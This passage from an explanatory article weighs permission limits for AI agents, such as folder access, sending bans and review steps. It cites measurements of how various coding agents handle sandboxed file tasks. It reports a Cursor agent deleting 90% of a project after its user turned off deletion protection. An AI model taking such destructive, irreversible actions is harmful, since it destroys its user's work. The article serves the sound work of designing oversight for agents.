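| Access to one folder | The agent can't file an invoice left on the desktop |
| No sending | The agent can't reply to a supplier or unsubscribe by email |
| Two permitted network destinations | The agent can't follow a link to download a bill |
| Credentials that expire without renewal | The agent can't work overnight |
| A monthly budget | The agent may stop halfway through a busy month |
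| Review before changes take effect | The owner has to check the changes, and other programs see the old files until then |

Zhong and colleagues measured some of these drawbacks on 112 simple file tasks, such as copying or deleting a file inside or outside a project folder.

| Setup | Tasks completed | User decisions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
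| Codex CLI | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

Gemini CLI completed 92% of the tasks inside the project folder but only 55% of those outside it, mostly because its built-in policy blocked access. Codex first ran commands in a sandbox, and when the sandbox blocked them, it asked to run them again outside. The products used different models, so their protections don't explain every difference. Comparing Claude Code with and without YoloFS is fairer, and YoloFS cut the number of decisions by more than half without reducing success. However, each task was a single operation, and longer jobs might need more decisions.

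A strict limit can also backfire if people turn it off. One user of the coding agent Cursor disabled its deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files. According to Zhong and colleagues, the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Strict limits are therefore best placed on actions that nobody can undo. The tidying agent can label, archive and move mail to the trash without asking, since the owner can reverse all of these. It should not be able to send mail or delete it permanently, which tidying rarely requires. This restriction would not work for an agent that pays suppliers or answers customers, because its job consists of irreversible actions. Its owner has to check the payments and replies, or limit their size and accept that some will be wrong.
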